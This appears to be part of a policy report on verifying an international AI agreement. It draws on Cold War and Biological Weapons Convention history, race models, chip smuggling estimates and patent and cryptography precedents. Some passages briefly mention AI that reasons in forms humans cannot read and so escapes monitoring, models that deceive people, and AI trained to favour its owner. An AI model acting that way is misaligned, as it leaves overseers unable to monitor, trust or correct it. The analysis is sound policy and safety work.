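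Bohr understood that open science alone would not reveal a secret factory. In a memorandum from March 1945, which the letter quotes, he wrote that everyone would need access to full information about scientific discoveries, and that "every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military," would also have to be open to international control. He expected this to work, provided that inspectors had a guaranteed right to look, because making the material for a bomb takes a distinctive kind of effort. Proposals for AI rely on chips and data centers in a similar way.

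No government adopted Bohr's plan for an open world, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew such openness would be out of character for the Soviet Union. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defense programs to some foreign scrutiny, including monitoring inside the country. During the same years, the Soviet government was hiding an enormous biological weapons program.

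### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no verification system. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year instead. These exchanges, called confidence-building measures, now cover laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programs. They also encourage countries to publish the results of biological research.

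Fewer than half of the treaty's members submitted a report in any year before 2021. Participation has since improved. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the treaty's tiny secretariat, says that the most reports submitted in a year is 113, and that 108 had already arrived by September 12, 2025. The treaty has 189 members, so about four in ten still do not report.

*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, found that countries had made only 31 of their 104 reports from 2023 public. The treaty gives nobody the job of analyzing the reports, and it is unclear how much governments use them. The study, which included interviews with 53 experts, concluded that the measures had made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance.

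Compulsory publication would fix some of this. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), a report on treaty talks that August, describes support for making the treaty's reports mandatory and calls to make more of them public. Bhutan argued that the main obstacle to reporting was a lack of resources, not of political will. Resources would be less of a problem for AI companies. But participants also confirmed that the reports are not designed for assessing compliance, and a legal duty to publish them would not make a government list its secret laboratories.

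The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the beginning. Its first declaration, in October 1987, listed five laboratories run by the Ministry of Defense (Leitenberg 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*). A State Department cable called the Soviet submission of data "a constructive action." But the declaration left out a large network of nominally civilian laboratories that the weapons program also used. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) puts the whole program at 40 to 50 facilities. The exchange covered only certain kinds of laboratory, so the Soviet Union may not have had to list them all, but anyone who relied on its declaration would have badly underestimated the program.

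The civilian network came to light in 1989, partly through that year's Soviet declaration, but Leitenberg gives most of the credit for uncovering the program to Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had directed one of the laboratories. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

Some work stayed secret even at the declared laboratories. One of the five was in Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak in 1979 killed 64 people by the Soviet doctors' count. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States blamed a leak from the military site. Listing the site did not settle the dispute, though investigators later traced the outbreak to it.

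The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson proposed a more demanding kind of openness in June 1991, in a UN newsletter that begins with de Jonge Oudraat's *Note from the Editor* (1991). He reasoned that a country could not develop biological weapons openly, so it could demonstrate compliance by showing that its program was open. Visitors should be able to enter any part of a declared facility, and foreign scientists might work there. Such access might have exposed the work at Sverdlovsk, but it would have done less to expose the undeclared laboratories, because Meselson left visits to such places for a later conference to consider.

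Publication also helped the Soviet program. According to Leitenberg's 2014 account, the US Defense Department carelessly released technical details of its biological bomblets in 1962 and 1972, and the Soviet Union apparently copied them.

### Deciding what counts as a violation

Pasechnik's evidence did not end the program. Between May 1990 and July 1991, senior American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as 15 times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it did and promised to abolish it, but talks on inspecting the military laboratories failed in 1996. Those laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

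The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. That only partly fits this case. The United States had reported Soviet violations every year since 1984 and kept raising them, but it had no good way to make the Soviets stop.

The two sides of an AI agreement might see the same experiment and disagree about whether it is allowed, whereas everyone agreed that biological weapons were illegal. Plan A's lack of a procedure for settling disputes matters most in such cases. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique, raises this problem and contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. It also argues that the gap is probably not an accident, because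 any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and the reverse.

The AI Futures Project argued in its defense that even a loose deal would improve on the present, but this did not satisfy him. He pointed out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether someone has launched a missile. The warning of a dangerous AI experiment would come from experts who often disagree. That would make it harder for outsiders to enforce the spirit of a vague rule, as Cotra hopes they could. They could complain, but the accused company could use the rule's vagueness to argue that it had done nothing wrong.

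An essay by Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI systems, makes the related objection that somebody has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or a covert project, and whether a safety case is sound. The essay points out that in Plan A's own failure scenarios the monitoring works, but officials defer to companies or explain the warnings away. Algorism expects the plan's defenders to answer that cheating would not be worthwhile. It accepts this for things inspectors can count, but says incentives cannot stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them.

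*AI 2040* accepts that governments would still have to make good decisions, but argues that courts could oversee officials more effectively if the evidence were public. That seems a stronger answer than Algorism's own remedy, a set of commitments to truthfulness, responsibility and similar virtues. A dishonest official could sign those commitments too, but public evidence would at least let other people contradict the official.

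A formal procedure for investigating suspected violations would help only if the accused could not block it. The Biological Weapons Convention has always let members ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as the United States and China do now.

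## Would seeing each other's research slow a race or speed it up?

Publication might also change how much rivals want to race. The AI Futures Project argues that a company has little reason to hurry toward a new training method if every competitor will get it at the same time. In formal models of technology races, the effect is more mixed, because a developer that can see a rival close behind may neglect safety to stay ahead.

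### Removing the reward for racing

Suppose a new method costs $60 million to discover and earns $10 million a month while its inventor is the only company using it. If the company can keep it secret for a year, it doubles its money. If the company has to publish at once and rivals need a month to copy the method, it loses $50 million, so it would probably never start the research.

The AI Futures Project's main example is AI that reasons in a form humans cannot read. Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose the written reasoning that lets people monitor today's models. But each company has an incentive to research alternatives in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, a company could see that no competitor was making a serious attempt. It would also know that competitors would immediately copy its own results, so it would have a model that was harder to monitor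 and no lead. Private government audits would not remove this incentive. A company that had already invested in the research might try to persuade the auditors that it was less dangerous than it sounded.

Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who works at an AI company, objected that compulsory disclosure would damage the incentive to invent new algorithms. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agreed but called this "a feature, not a bug." It wants to limit algorithmic progress because people can't be made to forget an algorithm they know. Plan A would also restrict this progress directly rather than rely only on reduced incentives.

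### The years when AI research was open

AI advanced quickly while companies were publishing many of their main ideas, which is a reason to doubt that openness slows research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online. Google's researchers published the transformer the same year, and Google's competitors built their own language models on it.

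Bostrom gave several reasons why companies might keep inventing things they could not keep secret. Good researchers like to publish, so openness helps with hiring. Copying an idea takes time, even when anyone is free to use it. A company can also profit from owning something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it invents a way to reach difficult ore that it owns. An AI company with more chips than anyone else would be in a similar position. Openness also reduces the time researchers waste repeating each other's work.

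He thought that one developer choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, but that a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down. In 2017, AI companies chose what to publish and could stop when their ideas became more valuable, as several later did. Their record shows that AI can advance quickly without much secrecy, but it doesn't show how much they would have invested if the law had required them to publish everything.

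Even if publication reduced spending on algorithms, companies could spend the money on chips instead. Bostrom points out that when everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data. An agreement to slow the race would therefore have to limit computing power as well.

### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when competitors know how capable each of them is. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so extra safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

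Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, both choose full safety if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team takes more risk because it will probably lose anyway.

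If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The team behind gets nothing from the leader's success, so it is willing to give up almost all its safety to win, and the leader would lose if it chose more safety than its lead allows.

If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.75 if it knew only its own capability, which gives a 25 percent chance of disaster. If it also knew its rival's capability, it would choose 0.3, and the chance would rise to 70 percent. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, the same information would reduce the chance of disaster from 10 percent to zero. Learning a rival's capability therefore increases the risk when the teams are close and reduces it when they are far apart.

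The table shows the average chance of disaster in this example and in one with less enmity and a smaller range of capabilities.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, a team can easily overtake its rival by cutting corners, so both teams take large risks even when each knows only its own capability. If they can also see each other's capability, some leaders will learn that the gap is wide and can be more careful. In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, but AI companies already know a good deal about theirs and cannot easily forget it.

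### When a small lead does not decide the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one country's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a country a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 88 percent when m is 20. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, making capabilities public raises the risk only when m is above about 6. At lower values, cutting corners improves a country's chances too little to be worth the danger, even against a close rival.

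Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in their early stages, when nobody knows which research will work. If they are right, openness about capabilities would help most early in a race and could become dangerous near the end. It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is now. A lead of a few months has not settled the race so far, but a company might think such a lead would matter much more once AI could do most AI research.

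Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases give the theory only modest support. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the United States, believing it was behind, rapidly built its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But learning the truth did not stop the buildup, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

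The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is a better example of public information starting a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, partly because the United States underestimated Soviet progress. He raised its priority after the launch, and the first American satellite was in orbit less than four months later.

### Seeing a rival's progress and copying its methods

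In these models, teams can learn how far ahead a rival is but cannot copy what it knows. Total research transparency would let them do both. Bostrom treats openness about capabilities and plans separately from openness about algorithms and code, because sharing algorithms and code would bring more developers close to the frontier. If a leader then needed six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI, or if the safe version of its AI ran much more slowly than the unsafe one, it might lose its lead to someone less careful. Having more developers near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

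In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If publication halves the lead, the chance rises to 70 percent. But publication might also make losing less bad, since the loser would share the winner's discoveries. If it halved the enmity as well, the chance would go back to 40 percent.

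Bostrom argues similarly, but without the formula, that developers who expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. This seems more plausible for companies than for the United States and China. Two companies with the same methods could both stay in business, but a government that could read its rival's code might still fear that the rival would put its larger supply of chips to military use.

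A wide gap can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a larger gap raises the risk if the rivals are very hostile and lowers it if they are not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The players had far less at stake than an AI company, but the result suggests that helping a trailing company catch up could remove one of its reasons to take risks.

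### Agreeing to slow down

If rivals can enforce a safety rule, learning that they are close need not make them less careful. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the stronger team would still win under a rule requiring full safety, but with no chance of disaster. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies. Two rival governments, or companies acting without a government, would have to rely mainly on threats, usually the threat to start racing again.

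Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when that threat is enough. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm that speeds up alone earns more until its rival notices and starts racing too, so it gains more from cheating the longer its progress stays hidden.

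An example with invented numbers shows how much a delay in noticing cheating can matter. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent. Safety improves half as fast as a firm progresses at full speed, firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year, and getting ahead of safety brings a 9 percent yearly risk of disaster. Under the formula, the firms can keep to a safe pace even if each takes up to six years to notice the other cheating. If the risk is 6 percent, they have to notice within 11 months. Below 5 percent they cannot keep to a safe pace at all, and above 10 percent they can, however long the delay.

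Even when a safe pace is possible, the firms may race, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too. The model probably also understates the temptation to hide progress, because it assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody. A real company could use such a system to speed up its own research.

Partial transparency could be worse than none, because detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If it is short, they will eventually stop, but each would rather wait for the other to stop first. When firms only partly trust each other to behave rationally, shortening the delay modestly can make waiting so attractive that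 neither stops early. Shortening it further can fix this by making it safe for a firm to stop and expect its rival to follow.

In both models, firms benefit from knowing how capable a rival is or whether it has stopped, which they can learn without seeing its methods. Publishing the methods might help prove that reported capabilities are accurate, but it would also help competitors catch up.

A leader could instead use its methods to bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The laggard can threaten to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A leader would have nothing left to offer once it had published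 everything, so it would want a binding promise of restraint before it started publishing.

### Research that companies would rather not publish

The AI Futures Project admits that publication could also lead to "safety theater," with companies avoiding tests that might embarrass them. A company that privately tests whether its model deceives people can fix what it finds before anyone else hears about it. If it must publish the results, a test with a 20 percent chance of revealing something that drives away $100 million of business has an expected cost of $20 million. Filtered transparency would lower that cost because only auditors and perhaps some other companies would see the results.

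Outsiders could run the missing tests. Bostrom thinks they might be especially useful for safety, because developers get regular feedback on what their AI can do but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. A competitor might happily pay to expose a rival's dangerous model, but it would be less eager to look for a flaw that its own model probably shared. Universities and nonprofits would have to look for these shared flaws, which would become more common if every company used the same published methods.

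Governments could also require particular tests, though that works best for known problems. For unknown problems, a regulator could reject a safety case from a developer that had not seriously searched for them. A company that skipped the research would then fail to get approval, which might matter more to it than a bad result.

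## How far would publication spread dangerous capabilities?

Covert projects and countries outside an agreement could read anything its parties published. Some of this spread is intentional, because the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. The danger comes from readers whom nobody inspects, and it depends on how much of AI progress they can copy and how much hardware they have.

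### Estimating the leak

The AI Futures Project guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency. Under filtered transparency, where the public sees only redacted reports, it guesses 47 percent. It guesses 14 percent if researchers had to stay sealed inside the site. The group calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts.

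The estimates depend mainly on how much progress comes from ideas and how much from large datasets. Anyone who reads about a new architecture can use it, but some training data and settings would stay private even under total research transparency. Under filtered transparency, the group expects most leaks of algorithms to come from what researchers remember, which redacting the reports doesn't prevent.

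The estimates don't specify a time period. A covert project would get a published idea almost at once but might wait years for a secret one to leak. The 20-point gap could therefore understate the real difference between publication and filtered transparency.

Suppose the declared projects become ten times more efficient, so one chip does what used to take ten. Efficiency gains multiply, so it makes sense to read the percentages on a logarithmic scale. A covert project that learns 67 percent of the progress then becomes 10^0.67, or 4.7, times more efficient. If it has 1.5 percent of the declared projects' computing power, its effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency) is 1.5 × 4.7 ÷ 10, or 0.7 percent of theirs.

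| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of progress that leaks | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| Covert project's gain in efficiency | 4.7 times | 3.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Effective compute with 1.5% of the hardware | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Effective compute with 10% of the hardware | 4.7% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| With 1.5% of the hardware, if it rediscovers half of what did not leak | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

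In this example, publication makes the covert project 1.6 times as powerful as filtered transparency would, and 3.4 times as powerful as sealing the sites would. Hiding more chips helps the project more than publication does, since increasing its share of the hardware from 1.5 to 10 percent makes it almost seven times as powerful. Secrecy achieves less if the project also makes its own discoveries. If it rediscovers half of what it couldn't copy, publication makes it only 1.8 times as powerful as sealing the sites would.

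These percentages compare the covert project with its rivals, which is the right comparison if the worry is military advantage. By that measure, the covert project falls behind even when everyone publishes, because the declared projects improve faster. But some dangers depend on an AI's absolute capabilities. For example, an AI that could help design a pandemic pathogen would be dangerous even if better ones existed.

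In absolute terms, the covert project would be much stronger than before. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 290 days. With the efficiency gains in the table, the project could get the same result in 62 days under publication, 98 under filtered transparency, or 210 if the sites were sealed.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

The 1.5 percent figure is the share of existing chips that the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to miss. Astral Codex Ten applies it to China's chips and reports the group's calculation that a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The group estimates that a Chinese project that starts hiding chips a year before the deal would have 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the example above is slightly above that range.

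Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips governments can lose track of. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

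Epoch AI's estimate combines evidence about chips leaving the legal supply chain with evidence about chips on sale in China. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two large cases make up most of that total. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI also had to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Its central assumption is that investigators detect 25 percent of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

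If smugglers did bring in 660,000 H100-equivalents, China had about 2 million in all, and the smuggled share would be 22 times the 30,000 that make up 1.5 percent of that total. Subtracting the publicly alleged cases still leaves about 360,000, or 18 percent of China's total. Even the known cases may not help inspectors much, because an indictment can show that chips went to China without showing which building they are in.

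The smuggling doesn't mean that China could hide a third of its chips from an agreement. The smugglers were evading American export rules. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise them fairly openly. Many buyers would have no reason to hide chips from inspectors unless their government asked them to. Training a frontier model also takes many chips working closely together, and a cluster of several hundred thousand would draw hundreds of megawatts.

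Records can also reveal a good deal after the fact. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government and company records and trade data from Southeast Asia to trace several likely routes for restricted chips, including purchases by universities. But it says the chips were still getting through in September 2026, almost four years after the first controls.

The worked example compares a covert project with all declared projects, so the relevant figure is its share of world computing power. The 360,000 chips missing from public allegations are about 1.6 percent of the world's total, which gives almost the same results as the example's 1.5 percent. If a covert project somehow got all 660,000 chips, it would have 1.4 percent of the declared projects' effective compute under total research transparency. At the top of Epoch AI's range, it would have 3.4 percent.

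Growth in computing power would shrink these shares. Plan A's scenario assumes 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be 0.3 percent of that. Smuggling could grow too, but old hidden chips would matter less each year. Partly for this reason, the plan lets computing power grow but tries to restrain algorithms, which covert projects can copy.

### Which discoveries are useful elsewhere?

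Some discoveries help anyone who learns of them, while others help little without a huge data center. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to separate the two by testing how individual innovations affect training efficiency. Most of the innovations tested gave small improvements that were about the same at every scale. At a training scale of 2 × 10^23 operations, these improvements added up to less than a tenfold gain and less than 10 percent of total progress.

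Most of the rest comes from innovations that become more useful as training runs grow. The main example is the transformer, which replaced an older kind of neural network called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could make progress look steadier than it was. If researchers keep comparing the latest models with an old method, the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, and people can seem to be constantly finding new algorithms.

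Publication would be less useful to a small project if the benefit of a new method grows with computing power. Suppose a method makes declared projects ten times more efficient, and its benefit is proportional to the amount of hardware raised to the power 0.2. A covert project with 1.5 percent as much hardware would get 0.015^0.2, or 43 percent, of the benefit, so it would become only 4.3 times more efficient even if it knew every detail of the method.

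A government's covert project might still be large enough to benefit from most of today's methods. Ten thousand H100s running for 290 days can do 500 times the 2 × 10^23 operations in that paper's comparison. The need for scale therefore protects better against amateurs and small companies than against states.

The division is also less clear than it sounds. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, the transformer made large training runs 10 to 50 times more efficient, while multi-query attention, another well-known change, did not improve training efficiency. The article uses DeepSeek-V3 as a case study of how far a developer could get if its supply of chips stopped growing. DeepSeek trained the model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. A covert project could easily have more hardware than that.

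Better data may matter more than better algorithms, as Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he also sees signs that new architectures and training methods have begun to contribute more. In a later discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, someone who had written a post under Beren's title said it now overclaimed, but that data still explained a nontrivial part of progress. If data explains a large part of it, less would leak, because a dataset can be far too big to memorize or send through a narrow channel.

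*AI 2040* would steer companies toward progress that is hard to copy, such as huge libraries of practice tasks for AI systems or software designed around particular chips. This would make publication safer but weaken public oversight. A company might use training data to make an AI favor its owner, and because the public couldn't see all of that data, the American and Chinese auditors would have to catch this.

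### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can copy some of a rival model's capabilities even if the rival keeps the model's weights and training methods secret. In distillation, the developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000.

A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese AI models (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier and that many American businesses use them. It argues that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are also helping to supply training data. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative and punishing illicit extraction, which gives it a reason to stress China's dependence on American work.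 In November 2026, Reuters reported that an American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Capabilities already spread within months, even though the leading American companies publish few of their methods. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI Performance Becomes Accessible on Consumer Hardware Within a Year* (2025) found that a single high-end gaming chip could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so this doesn't mean individuals could train such models.

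A covert project can already use downloadable models and question the best public ones, and publication would add to what it gets this way. Filtered transparency would leave both routes open, since it also keeps frontier models available to the public. Companies can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk, but a careful customer could spread the questions over many accounts. However, distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, works best for catching up. To get ahead of the models it copies, a project would need its own methods or ones that somebody else had published.

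### A method that needs few chips

The leak estimates assume that future discoveries will broadly resemble past ones. Some critics of Plan A think a researcher could find a much more efficient way for machines to learn, and that anyone who read about it could build dangerous AI on modest hardware. If so, counting chips would no longer work as verification. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, because a few scattered supercomputers are too easy to hide.

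The human brain is a reason to take this seriously. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 operations a second was probably enough to match the brain, though he thought the figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. One H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 30 years of operation comes to just under 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the 10^26 cap in the earlier examples. A hundred H100s could perform that many in less than ten months.

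Nobody knows how to train an AI as efficiently as the brain learns, and the brain may benefit from what it inherited from evolution. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a new approach to replace today's language models, and he thinks researchers will find it through small experiments that they publish freely. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch.

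Training costs have already fallen a long way without such a breakthrough. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the public program nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs 600 times less to train, partly because hardware is cheaper. By the post's estimate, changes to the core learning algorithm produced the transformer and perhaps another tenfold gain in efficiency since 2018. That progress is much slower than Byrnes's scenario would require. But researchers were mostly improving one kind of system during this period, so these measurements are weak evidence of how efficient a different kind might be.

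Plan A recognizes the problem. In its scenario, the two governments ban models that keep learning after release, but by then anyone can read about the method. The AI Futures Project says the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. A ban would keep the method out of declared data centers and might discourage further work, but a covert project would already have what it needed to start. The two governments could avoid this only by deciding which kinds of research to forbid before anyone got results.

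### Restricting research and its circulation

After the AI Futures Project released Plan A, one critic in the online discussion proposed almost the opposite of compulsory publication. Only people with security clearances could learn advanced AI methods, and sharing them with anyone else would be a serious crime. China and the US would each keep officials and researchers in the other's labs at all times. The critic meant these rules to slow research drastically, since most technical progress has come from people freely sharing their insights.

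The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which would restrict the research itself. The parties, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 operations.

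Those limits are strict, but an AI that learned as efficiently as the brain might barely fit under them. So the draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training AI with hardware that inspectors don't track. Governments would enforce this ban by law and check compliance in several ways, including interviews with researchers. The ban seems much harder to police than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work on an idea with pencil and paper, and inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

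A ban on large-scale AI could also make a hidden project more important. A project with 100,000 chips would have 0.05 percent of the computing power in a world with 200 million chips. If other countries had dismantled most of theirs, those 100,000 might be the largest AI cluster in the world. A country would then have more to gain by cheating, even though it would have fewer published methods to work with.

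Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion pointed out a problem with two governments sharing research secrets. If American and Chinese researchers worked in each other's labs, both governments would learn about any extremely efficient method. They are also the two parties best able to build covert projects. Each could run the method on a few hidden machines, and each would know that the other could too. The agreement would then last only if both governments feared losing control of the AI so much that they held back even when they expected the other to cheat.

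The critic replied that two governments having such a method would be better than everyone having it, but would still probably lead to human extinction within three years. He saw delaying the discovery as the main benefit of secrecy, which makes his proposal more a way to slow research than a way to verify an agreement. Kokotajlo answered that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, though he was open to tougher rules if governments were willing to impose them.

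In the same discussion, a supporter of Plan A suggested the intermediate option of letting algorithms improve while governments tightly restrict the supply of chips, and thought this might often buy 15 to 30 years. Under that plan, publication would do less damage if most useful discoveries need large computers than if a small cluster is enough.

### When patent applications became public

Governments have forced inventors to disclose their work sooner by changing patent law. The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent. Under a law passed in 1999, it publishes most of them 18 months after filing, with exceptions for applications under secrecy orders and for inventors who agree not to seek patents abroad.

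Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, measured the effects of the law, which brought disclosure forward by about two years for most US patents. The law did not affect European patents, so the researchers compared the US patents with European ones on the same inventions to separate its effects from other trends. Later inventors began citing the US patents sooner and more often, a sign that the ideas were spreading faster. Overlap between very similar patents fell, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, so inventors were probably wasting less effort repeating others' work.

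After the law, companies spent more on research in fields where patents had been slow to arrive, which were the fields where it brought disclosure forward the most. Each standard deviation of extra delay was associated with a 4 percent rise in research spending. This does not necessarily contradict the AI Futures Project's hope that compulsory publication would reduce the incentive to look for new algorithms, because a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using the invention for about 20 years. An AI company that had to publish its methods would get no such right, and a covert project would ignore such a right anyway.

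The finding about faster spread is more relevant to AI, because later inventors could learn from a published application whether or not they were allowed to use the invention. The effect on AI might be greater, since engineers can often start using a new training method within weeks. But inventors choose what to patent, while compulsory publication would also reveal companies' most valuable methods, which they usually don't patent if they think they can keep them secret.

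Governments could also copy the 18-month delay. If the efficiency of training methods tripled each year, a covert project using methods 18 months old would need about five times as much computing power as a declared project to get the same result. But for those 18 months, outsiders couldn't use the research to look for violations or mistakes in a safety case, and the two governments would have to rely on their own inspectors.

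## What happened when governments tried to keep cryptography secret?

Instead of requiring publication, a government can try to stop researchers from spreading a dangerous method, as the United States did with cryptography. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had a near monopoly on the subject. Then universities and companies began working on it, and for more than twenty years officials used a series of legal tools to control what they published and sold.

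### What the NSA feared

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, set out the NSA's concerns. Foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the agency could not easily break, or learn from published research that their existing ciphers were weak and replace them. A discovery could also endanger American codes, which was serious because cipher machines stay in use for decades. Some American equipment in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on machines that would have to last until 2030.

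The NSA could not easily say which papers worried it, because naming them would tell foreign governments where to look. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the Stanford professor Martin Hellman asked NSA staff which areas of cryptography he should avoid, and they would not tell him. The NSA's declassified history of the period records that some officials wanted to do nothing, because they thought any public discussion might prompt other countries to buy better cipher machines.

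Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977, and in January 1979 he gave the first public speech by anyone in that post. He said that uncontrolled publication put the national interest in danger, and pointed out that the agency would not still be intercepting messages if it did not "at least occasionally enjoy some cryptanalytic successes." Some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, quotes Inman's reply: "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little."

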